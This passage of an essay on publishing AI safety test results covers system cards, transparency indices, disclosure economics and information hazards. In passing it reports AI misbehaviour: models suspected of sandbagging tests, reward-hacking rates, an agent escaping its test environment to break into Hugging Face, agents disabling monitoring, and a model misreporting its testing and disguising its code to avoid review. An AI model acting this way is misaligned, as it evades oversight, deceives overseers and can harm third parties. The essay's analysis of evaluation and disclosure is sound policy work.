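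Mowshowitz wanted more curiosity about why some scores fell, and presumed OpenAI must have some idea. He suspected that the model had recognised the tests and held back. When a company reports a lower score without explaining it, readers can't tell whether the model is weaker or the measurement is worse.

OpenAI described what each of its five AI research tests involves. In one, the model has to use the code and logs from a failed OpenAI experiment to find out why it failed. In another, it has to shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy. Mowshowitz was struck by how far the score on the training test had risen. He thinks the five tests are too few to give a good picture on their own, but enough when combined with experience of the model inside the company. Readers outside OpenAI don't have that experience, so they depend on the company's account of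 it to judge the High rating on self-improvement.

Outside evaluators who publish their own reports can provide comparisons that a developer has little reason to highlight. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that the model responded correctly to 99% of the safe prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. Without that comparison, a reader might have assumed that 66% was the best current safeguards could do.

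### Grading whole companies

The 2025 edition of the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scored developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Part of the fall may be because the index added questions and graded some companies for the first time. Developers disclosed the least about training data, computing power and what happens after release.

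For the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, outside experts graded eight companies on information sharing and on other matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C-plus and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba a D-minus. The experts worked from public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, so a company that does good work in private and reports little of it would get a low grade.

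In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a stricter assessment that covered only safety frameworks. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had quantified how much risk they would accept or said clearly which abilities would make them pause development. Anthropic and OpenAI have since revised their policies or announced that they would, so the individual scores are out of date.

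These grades are useful for comparing companies' openness and commitments, and they put some pressure on the companies near the bottom. They don't measure how dangerous the models are. IBM scored 95 because it explains its models thoroughly, and it would keep that score even if one of them turned out to be easy to misuse. A company can also promise excellent tests in its framework and then run them badly.

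Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker measures AI models on 17 indicators, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. One indicator is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in a scoring system to get a high score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

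Google's newest models did best on another indicator, resistance to instructions hidden in documents or web pages. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. A single grade for Google could not convey both results.

The tracker also has weaknesses. It has only 25 scenarios, so a model that handles a few badly can get a high rate, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Gray Swan says it funds its own public assessments and controls the conclusions, but it has developed a set of safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Even so, the tracker's results can contradict a developer's account of its model, whereas a transparency index mostly records whether the developer gave an account.

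### Late and missing reports

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI and Google both released models without a report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March without a model card. The company told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April. The report that Reed and colleagues graded is dated 27 June, three months after people started using the model.

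On 14 April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. The company told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get one. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later.

Google's "experimental" label doesn't change the risks a model poses once the public can use it, and a report would be most useful to users in the first weeks after release. OpenAI had a better argument than Google, because readers would learn little from a full set of dangerous-capability tests on a model weaker than one already tested. But the public had to take OpenAI's word that GPT-4.1 was weaker in dangerous capabilities. A page comparing its scores with an earlier model's would have been enough to support the claim.

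OpenAI has since largely adopted a solution of this kind. The company collects its reports on a page called *Deployment safety*, where lesser models and updates appear as addenda to the card of a related model. GPT-6.1 Terra, for instance, has an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. The page also includes cards for image generators and for a model that detects images of child sexual abuse, none of which are frontier models in the usual sense.

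Published results don't always cover every version of a model that a company sells. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) does not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, and critics complained that Pro had no system card. Since versions can differ in ability, a card should state which products its results apply to and which they don't.

A developer that publishes on time can also publish results that are still changing. OpenAI issued the GPT-6 Astra card on the day of release, 3 September. The next day Fortune reported that OpenAI had raised some of the model's evaluation scores during a rare delay in publishing its announcement. Reuel and Hardy pointed out that a company can very quickly rerun a test under different conditions until it gets a better score.

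Publishing only the best result from repeated runs is misleading for some tests but not others. For a dangerous ability, a cautious reader wants the highest score, because an attacker can also keep trying. For honesty or resistance to misuse, publishing only the best run makes the model look safer than it is. Readers can judge whether a score is misleading only if the developer reports how many times it ran the test and what it changed between runs.

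## The case for publishing test results, and the objections

If a developer tested a model carefully and acted on what it found, its customers would get the same model whether or not it published the results. The case for publishing therefore depends on what people outside the company do with the results, including people whose scrutiny it would rather avoid.

### What outsiders can do with the results

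Published results let outsiders check whether a company followed its own policy. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that had reached the High threshold for cyber risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared that rating with OpenAI's framework and alleged that the company had released the model without the special safeguards against deception and sabotage that the framework called for at that level. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods.

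Outsiders could raise the question only because OpenAI had published both the rating and the framework. But OpenAI wrote the rule, and it explained what the rule meant in the report on the model that had reached the threshold. A company that expects such scrutiny also has a reason to write vaguer rules, because critics will find it harder to show that it broke them.

Outsiders can also find mistakes, though mainly ones visible in the published text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 called the risk from the model's own misconduct "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body. Any careful reader could have spotted the inconsistency, and Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June 2026, 16 days after publication. However, only people with access to a private test's questions can find a faulty one.

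Few published test results are checked by a second party. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 tests. For 98.2% of the model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings probably explain many of these gaps, but a reader who has only one figure can't tell whether there is a gap.

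Testers can learn from each other's reports too. McCaslin and colleagues argue that detailed reports would let researchers review and build on one another's tests, and point out that clinical medicine and other established fields benefited from reporting standards. For example, when OpenAI tested its o3 model on a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods, it had the model write its own answers, which made the test harder and more realistic. Other developers can adopt the change only if OpenAI describes it precisely. But if the description includes the questions, later models may learn the answers in training.

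Governments and defenders want results early so they have time to prepare. McCaslin and colleagues think early results matter most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it can't take them back. A system card published on launch day comes too late to help anyone prepare for the model it describes, but it can still help them prepare for later ones. For example, a hospital that reads about a new hacking ability in an expensive, restricted model has some time to repair its systems before cheaper models have the same ability.

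Even this warning may be less useful than it used to be. Economists who study software flaws usually assume that whoever has the fix can protect users by choosing when to disclose the flaw. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how to release AI models, argues that timing stops protecting anyone once AI makes searching for flaws almost free, because attackers will find the flaw with or without the announcement. Defenders then have a head start only while they have the newest model and attackers have the previous one. If that is right, defenders gain more time from early access to a model, which Anthropic gave them with Mythos Preview, than from a published score.

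The remaining argument is that customers could compare models and reward the safer ones. At present they would struggle to compare them. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Test names can also be misleading. In one of their examples, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is for a version called MATH-500.

Better reports would let customers compare models properly but wouldn't give them a reason to, since most victims of a catastrophe would have no connection to the company. Customers do read the terms that affect them. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Microsoft restricted its staff's use of that model because Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days to run its safety filters. Microsoft objected to how its own data would be handled, not to the model's test results.

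### Vioxx, Volkswagen and the trial registries

Advocates of publication often cite industries that hid bad results. These cases support publication, but not always for the reasons advocates give.

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In November 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a trial of about 8,000 people, which reported 17 heart attacks among those taking Vioxx and 4 among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck said the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. The article omitted three more heart attacks in the Vioxx group. In 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern, because at least two authors had known about the three cases months before publication. The authors replied that the cases fell after the trial's cut-off date for counting such events.

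Even the incomplete figures were useful. In 2001 three outside cardiologists, Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol, analysed the public data on Vioxx and similar drugs and warned of a possible risk to the heart. But publication did not oblige anyone to act. Merck kept selling the drug until September 2004, when a new trial settled the argument by finding that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo.

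A drug trial can count heart attacks, but AI developers are trying to prevent catastrophes that have not happened yet, so their tests measure substitutes. People would still disagree about the risk even if they had a complete set of scores. Developers can also add filters to a model after release, whereas Merck could not make Vioxx safer once patients had it.

Volkswagen's engineers cheated on official emissions tests by writing software that recognised a test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while it ran. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The researchers published their report in May 2014, California's regulator investigated, and in September 2015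 Volkswagen admitted using the software, which it had installed in about 11 million cars worldwide.

If Volkswagen had published every official test in full, its cars would still have looked clean. The case therefore supports outside testing more than publication by the manufacturer. AI models can also recognise tests, but a model can learn to do so without anyone at the company intending it. The university's researchers could get the cars without Volkswagen's help, whereas AI evaluators need the developer's permission to test a model without its safeguards. The researchers could also compare their readings with a legal limit, but there is no such limit for a model's skill at hacking.

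Medicine offers the best evidence on what happens when a whole field tries to stop selective reporting. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the US drug regulator's records, which had the results of all 74 trials studied. The regulator judged 38 trials positive, and the companies published 37 of these. Of the other 36, the companies left 22 unpublished and published 11 as though they had succeeded. As a result, 94% of the trials published in journals appeared positive, whereas the regulator judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

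Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial and its main outcome in a public database before they enrol patients. This lets readers check whether the outcome in the article is the one the researchers set out to measure. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) made this check for 323 published trials. Only 147 were adequately registered, and in 46 of those the published main outcome differed from the registered one. Mathieu and colleagues could tell what effect the change had in 23 of the 46, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result.

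Legal duties to publish clinical trial results helped less than lawmakers hoped. A US law of 2007 requires the sponsors of many trials to post results within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that sponsors had posted results for 64% of the 4,209 trials whose results were due, and had done so on time for 41%. The researchers blamed a lack of enforcement.

Some evidence also suggests that registration works. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by one US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over those years too, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but its size suggests that some earlier successes came from choosing the main outcome afterwards.

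A clinical trial runs for years with a fixed treatment, while a developer may test dozens of versions of a model in a month, so registering every run would be unworkable. But a developer could register the few tests on which its release decision depends and state in advance what score would change that decision. The regulator's archive would be harder to copy. Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished antidepressant trials because a regulator already had the results, and outsiders rarely hold a comparable record of a developer's tests.

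### Why a bad result can hide

Economists have studied when firms will reveal bad news without being forced to. Grossman and Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, gave the optimistic answer. Suppose firms' products are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in safety, everyone knows each firm has tested its product, and a firm can stay silent about its result but can't fake it. If all the firms stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 would do better by publishing. Once they do, buyers know that the silent firms average 0.25, so every firm above 0.25 publishes as well. The process continues until every firm except the worst has a reason to publish.

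Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that when outsiders can't tell whether a firm has tested, a firm with bad results can stay silent, because its silence may just mean that it has no results.

Let *p* be the probability that a firm has tested. The silent firms fall into two groups. Untested firms make up a share 1 − *p* of all firms and have an average safety of 1/2. Firms that tested and got a result below some cut-off *t* make up a share *pt*, with an average of *t*/2. Buyers value a silent firm at the average of the two groups together. A firm with a result of exactly *t* gains nothing by publishing or by staying silent, so *t* must equal that average:

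*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *p* *t*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* *t*].

The solution is *t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

| Probability that a firm has tested | Results below this stay hidden | Share of all firms that are silent | Share of silent firms hiding a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When half the firms have tested, those with results in the bottom 41% keep quiet, and most silent firms have not tested. When nine in ten have tested, only those with results in the bottom 24% keep quiet, and buyers should suspect a silent firm of hiding a bad result. Publishing the fact that a test took place, even without the score, therefore puts pressure on a firm to publish the score as well.

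The largest AI developers almost certainly test their models, because they say that they do, but it is much less likely that they have run any particular test. When DeepSeek reported no biology or hacking tests for its R1 model, readers could not tell whether it had run any. Similarly, if a developer publishes 40 results, readers cannot tell whether it ran 40 tests or 60. This doubt makes it easier for developers to withhold results unnoticed. A complete list of the tests a developer ran would remove much of this doubt, even if the developer withheld some of the scores.

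### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that making firms publish every test result they have can backfire if firms may still choose whether to test.

The same example shows why. Suppose disclosure is voluntary and *p* is 0.5. An untested firm has to stay silent, and buyers value it at *t*, or 0.41. A firm that tests can publish a result above 0.41 and conceal one below it, so on average buyers value it at (1 + *t*²)/2, or about 0.59. Testing is therefore worth about 0.17 on the safety scale, and the firm will test if testing costs less than that.

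Now suppose the law requires firms to publish any test results they have but does not require them to test. A firm that publishes nothing must not have tested, so buyers value it at 0.5. A firm that tests has to publish whatever it finds, which is also worth 0.5 on average. Testing was worthwhile when the firm could hide a bad result, but now it gains nothing on average, so even a small cost will deter it.

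In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) argue that a duty to disclose lets consumers make better use of what firms know, but that freedom to keep quiet can lead firms to find out more. Either policy can be better, depending on which effect is larger. Lawmakers can avoid this trade-off by requiring firms to test as well as to publish.

Several of the economic models' assumptions fit AI badly. In these models, a firm tests only to impress buyers. An AI developer also needs to know whether its system will delete customers' files or break out of a test environment, so it would keep testing even if it had to publish the results. But it might test half-heartedly and publish the resulting low score for dangerous behavior in full, without lying. A duty to test would do little to prevent this unless it also specified how hard the testers must try.

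The theory also assumes that safety is a single number that buyers want to be high. But an AI model's skill at finding software flaws endangers the public and also appeals to security firms, so a developer may willingly publish a result that the theory expects it to hide. Buyers will also penalize a developer for withholding results only if they care about the dangers those results would reveal, which is doubtful when the likely victims are strangers. Under this theory, AI developers therefore have less reason to volunteer bad results than, say, the makers of a drug that harms the people who take it.

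### Cost, secrecy and lawsuits

System cards have become very long, with the one for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 running to 319 pages, and a company in a hurry could reasonably complain about the work. But most of that work goes into tests the developer needed for its own release decision. Writing up the results takes far less, and McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template for the essentials. Reuel and colleagues sympathise with the complaint, observing that new forms make developers repeat work they have already done for their system cards, and that few developers have adopted them. Their own system collects what it can automatically from existing sources.

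Delay is a more serious problem, since a launch may have to wait for the report. Rushing the report can lead to errors, as Anthropic's two rounds of corrections within 16 days suggest. A developer could publish its main results and conclusions at release and the supporting detail a few weeks later. Small companies have a stronger case for relief, because a report costs them about as much as it costs a large company, and their models are usually less dangerous.

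The objection about trade secrets is harder to answer. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over outside evaluators' reports in early October 2026, partly because they feared the findings would reveal proprietary information. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. A person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that the information they consider crucial intellectual property can be the same information needed to judge a model's risk.

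Publishing test details can reveal trade secrets, but only to a limited extent. A rival learns nothing useful from the number of questions in a virology test or the score of the experts who took it. It might learn a good deal from the tools and prompts that got the best performance out of a model, or from a description of the training data. Developers have often omitted both kinds of detail, and trade secrecy can't explain why they omitted the first.

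Secrecy can also influence a report even when the developer has no formal veto. METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. The two organizations told Reuters that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

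Lawyers may also advise against publishing because a candid report can become evidence. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. Two weeks later, a group of state attorneys general accused the company, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), of failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. California sued the company in November.

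California's complaint draws on what OpenAI had published. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cites the company's October report that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that he pointed to nearly a decade of warnings by the company about AI-powered cyberattacks. Such statements help a prosecutor argue that a company knew the danger. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

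These are allegations, and OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also cites its detailed technical and independent reports, which the other side uses too, as proof that it took the incident seriously.

OpenAI would have been sued even if it had stayed silent. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and Bonta's complaint also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency. Courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, as happened to Merck, which agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US claims over Vioxx. But this argument for disclosure applies only when harm occurs and somebody sues. If a worrying test result never leads to an accident, the company that kept it private has avoided a legal risk and lost nothing.

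Pilots in the United States who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential safety programme can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. A similar protection could encourage AI developers to publish failures, but if it were too broad, it would also shield companies that had been reckless, as long as they reported what they did accurately.

### Flattering tests, alarming findings and rivals

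A developer that controls its own report can publish only the tests that suit it. In a March 2025 review of reporting practices, Bowen and colleagues found that Google's published tests of dangerous abilities in Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, while Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 and 3.5 covered only a "low-refusal" version. Meta described its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, reporting no meaningful help to malicious users. Because the reports differed so much, readers could not have used them to rank the three developers' models.

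A selective report can be worse than none, because a reader who sees no results at least knows that the question is open. This is an argument for developers to publish fuller reports and name the important tests in advance, as is done in medicine. It supports publishing nothing only if nobody can make developers do this.

Critics also raise nearly the opposite complaint, that developers publish frightening results to advertise how capable their models are. Anthropic at first judged its Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company released one to the public with extra safeguards in June 2026, little more than a week after it had confidentially filed to sell shares on the stock market. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that a hidden restriction in the new model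 supported the view that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

A company's motive for publishing a result does not make the result false. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and found the hacking ability that Anthropic described. Readers can also look for findings that make a model look bad. The Fable and Mythos card reports that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also describes a case in which the model claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it had not, and another in which it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. Critics would have much better grounds for suspicion if a card reported only dangers that impress investors.

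Published results might also push rivals to move faster. In the same card, Anthropic expresses a broader fear of "accelerating other AI developers" that might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It responded by limiting the help Fable gives with building large models, and continued to publish scores.

After a release, rivals can test the model themselves, so the developer reveals little to them by publishing its results. But a report on an unreleased model may be the only sign of an advance that competitors could not otherwise measure, and learning that something is possible can be enough to make them try it. The public also knows least about unreleased models, so the objection is strongest where publication would add most to public knowledge. It would be hard to show how often a safety result has made a rival speed up, since the launch of a better product already gives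 rivals plenty of reason to hurry.

### Decisions that publication changed

The hidden restriction that Ball attacked is the clearest case of a system card forcing a developer to change course. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and a paragraph in the card disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help to people building frontier models. According to the original wording, preserved by Willison (2026), these new limits would "not be visible to the user", whereas Fable openly handed requests about hacking or biology to a less powerful model.

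Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, including some who usually side with the company on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" that he could lose access in an underhand way to a leading model for his work. By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. On 11 June it revised the card to describe a safeguard that, like the others, switches to an older model.

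Without that paragraph, users would have struggled to discover the restriction, which was reversed two days after it was disclosed. But the paragraph described a policy rather than a test result, and the people who objected were customers whose own work the restriction would have spoiled.

There is much less evidence that publishing a test result has changed a developer's decision. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex led to a dispute over wording. California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, but its case grew out of an attack on another company, and a report on a pre-release test would probably not have led to a lawsuit. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra after its tests showed a Critical level of hacking skill, but it might have done the same if it had never intended to publish the results.

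Publication could also have an effect before the card comes out, because staff who know that outsiders will read it may fix a fault to avoid reporting it. Nobody outside the company would see this happen, so the small number of documented effects is weak evidence that publication has no effect. Former employees could say how often it happens, and so could evaluators who work inside the companies, if their agreements let them describe what changed between a card's first and final drafts.

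## What is dangerous to publish, and how to publish the rest

A developer may hold back a test result to protect itself from lawsuits or rivals, but doing so may also protect other people, because some of what testers learn would help an attacker. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the University of Oxford, called this kind of danger an information hazard, which he defined as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it.

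### Data, ideas and attention

Several of Bostrom's categories apply to a test report. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. In a test report, this could be a model's correct answer to a question about making a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without details. Bostrom's example is using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A threat model that described a new route to mass harm would be an idea hazard, even if it left out every technical step.

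An attention hazard arises when someone points out the importance of information that is already public. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A developer could make the same mistake by announcing which kind of attack its model helps with most.

McCaslin and colleagues give examples of information that could be a security risk in a report on chemical and biological tests, such as detailed accounts of how to acquire a weapon or complete a critical part of an attack, and little-known details of specific pathogens. These are mostly data hazards, which are the easiest to remove because an editor can delete a sequence or a procedure without changing the argument around it. An idea is harder to remove because the argument may depend on it.

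The danger of publishing a result depends on how much it gives an attacker beyond what was already available. A textbook fact adds little, but a report can help an attacker by confirming which of many published methods works. Negative results can also help, because an attacker who reads expert reviewers' explanations of why a model's plan would fail can avoid wasting time on it.

### What each part of a report gives away

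A report's conclusions usually carry much less risk than the material behind them.

| Part of the report | What readers learn | What an attacker gains beyond existing sources | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | How capable the model is, and whether it has improved | Little, except a hint about which model to try | Publish |
| Threat model | Which harm the test concerns and why the ability matters | Little from a broad account, but possibly a lot from a new or detailed route | Publish the type of attacker, the harm and the ability, and leave out the steps |
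| Test items | Whether the test is hard and relevant | Little from most questions, but a lot from some model answers | Publish a harmless or redacted sample |
| Transcripts | How the model succeeded or failed, and whether it cheated | Sometimes working instructions or attack code | Publish excerpts |
| Elicitation methods | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak attempt | A way to get more from the model, and perhaps to remove its refusals | Describe the tools and effort, and withhold the exact prompts or training data |
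| Safeguard weaknesses | How far to trust the protections | A working way past them, until the developer fixes it | Tell the developer first, then publish the type of weakness |
| Software flaws found | What the model can do against real systems | A way into other people's computers | Tell the software's maintainers first, and publish after a fix |

Publishing even a score can create some risk. A criminal can learn from FAR.AI's price comparison which models are easiest to jailbreak, but could also find this out cheaply by testing the models. Customers and regulators are unlikely to run the experiment themselves, so they gain more from publication than the criminal does.

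Test items can remain informative after heavy redaction. McCaslin and colleagues include a sample question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen and the characteristic to be enhanced blacked out. Readers can still see that the model must produce a detailed four-part protocol, including a way to check that it worked. According to a note, the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty and typical of the test in its level of detail. This shows readers that the test requires planning as well as recall.

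Publishing elicitation methods creates a more direct conflict. Readers need them to judge a low score, but attackers could use them to get dangerous work out of a model. Much of the description is harmless, such as the number of attempts, the token limit and whether the testers used fine-tuning, though the prompts that worked may be dangerous to publish.

The danger of publishing a transcript depends on the kind of test. A record of a model deleting the wrong file in a mock office endangers nobody, but a successful answer to a weapons question may be the most dangerous document the developer has. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, it removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some details of a checklist that OpenAI had completed, and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR listed these categories in an online comment, in three lines that would not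 help an attacker, and said that the redactions had not affected the evaluation's conclusions or tone.

### Trade secrets and leaked questions

Developers also withhold information to keep their methods from competitors and to keep test questions out of future models' training data. Neither reason has to do with attackers. Bostrom counts a firm's loss of intellectual property as a hazard too, though the harm falls on the firm.

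The reason for keeping information secret determines who may see it and how long it should stay secret. A government biologist and a biologist at a rival company can both safely read a dangerous test question if they keep it confidential. A trade secret is safe with the government biologist but not with the rival. A harmless question that a developer wants to keep out of training data could go to both, as long as neither puts it on the open internet, and the developer can publish it after retiring the test. A trade secret loses its value when competitors catch up, while a method for making a weapon may stay dangerous for decades.

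These reasons can overlap. A description of how a developer got the best performance from a model could help both criminals and competitors. If a report leaves it out for both reasons, it should give both, because readers who see only "security" beside an omission can't tell that the company also had money at stake.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced a similar problem in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Their supporters argued that the results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics feared that somebody would use the papers to make a pandemic virus.

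In December 2011 the US government's advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The government also wanted to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody found a workable system in time. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March the US board reviewed revised versions, which made clearer, among other things, that ferrets infected with Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. The board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

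The board's original plan was sensible in theory, but it depended on an institution that didn't exist. AI developers are better placed because government institutes in Britain and the United States already test models and handle confidential results, and only a few people need the dangerous details of a test. Flu surveillance, by contrast, involves laboratories worldwide, so any list of approved readers would have been long and politically difficult to draw up.

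The dispute also started late, after Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011. By the time the board gave its advice, the idea was public and only the data could still be protected. A developer should decide what is sensitive before its staff discuss a result in talks, on social media or with investors.

### Software flaws, and why AI may differ

Security researchers settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them a deadline, then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, normally allows 90 days. If the maintainers fix the flaw in that time, the team publishes 30 days after the fix so that users can install it first.

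The deadline keeps researchers from publishing at once, which would give criminals a head start, and keeps vendors from delaying publication indefinitely, in which case they might never repair the flaw. Since 2025 Project Zero has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product it affects and when the deadline expires. The public learns that a problem exists and that somebody is responsible for fixing it, without learning how to exploit it.

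A developer can apply this to software flaws that its model discovers. OpenAI's count of the Linux flaws that GPT-6 Cyber helped to exploit shows the model's skill without showing anyone how to attack. But a count in the hundreds is itself a problem, because a 90-day deadline works only if maintainers can handle the number of reports they receive. Many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers. If they can't fix the flaws in time, publishing them after the deadline would leave users exposed.

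The precedent fits other test results less well. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. They consider whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and can use it, whether a fix exists, how much effort people will put into finding it, and how easily it will spread. Publication helps defenders in software because a vendor can often write a patch and send it to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe expect it to help defenders less in AI, because many misuses of AI exploit people and social institutions, which nobody can patch.

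Their argument is about AI research in general, and it supports publishing some test results and withholding others. A jailbreak is much like a software flaw. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change a filter overnight, faster than most software companies can get a fix to their users. But the same jailbreak may work on other companies' models, so those companies also need a warning before publication. The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, which gives them a channel for such warnings. A disclosed jailbreak will work indefinitely on a model with published weights.

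A finding that a model can help someone make a weapon is at the other extreme. The developer can restrict the model but can't make people less vulnerable to the weapon, and developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment takes much longer than 90 days. Publishing the details would give attackers something they can use now, with little that most defenders can act on. Publishing the conclusion still makes sense, because governments need to know to prepare.

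### Hazardous or merely embarrassing

Outsiders can't tell whether a withheld passage was dangerous. A developer could describe a failed test, an embarrassing mistake or a weak safeguard as an information hazard, and critics would look irresponsible for demanding its release. Staff might do this in good faith, because people who would rather not publish something will easily think of a way it could be misused.

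Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its filters against biological weapons requests had been off for 11 months on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news report, reports 133 million conversations from about 50,000 vetted contractors. An internal setting had switched off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use. The gap had closed in April, so an attacker who read about it in August gained nothing. Anthropic published it even though it could easily have called it a sensitive security matter.

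According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft of the same report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and began by disclosing the model's own conflict of interest. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* reports that the model found the draft mostly candid, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

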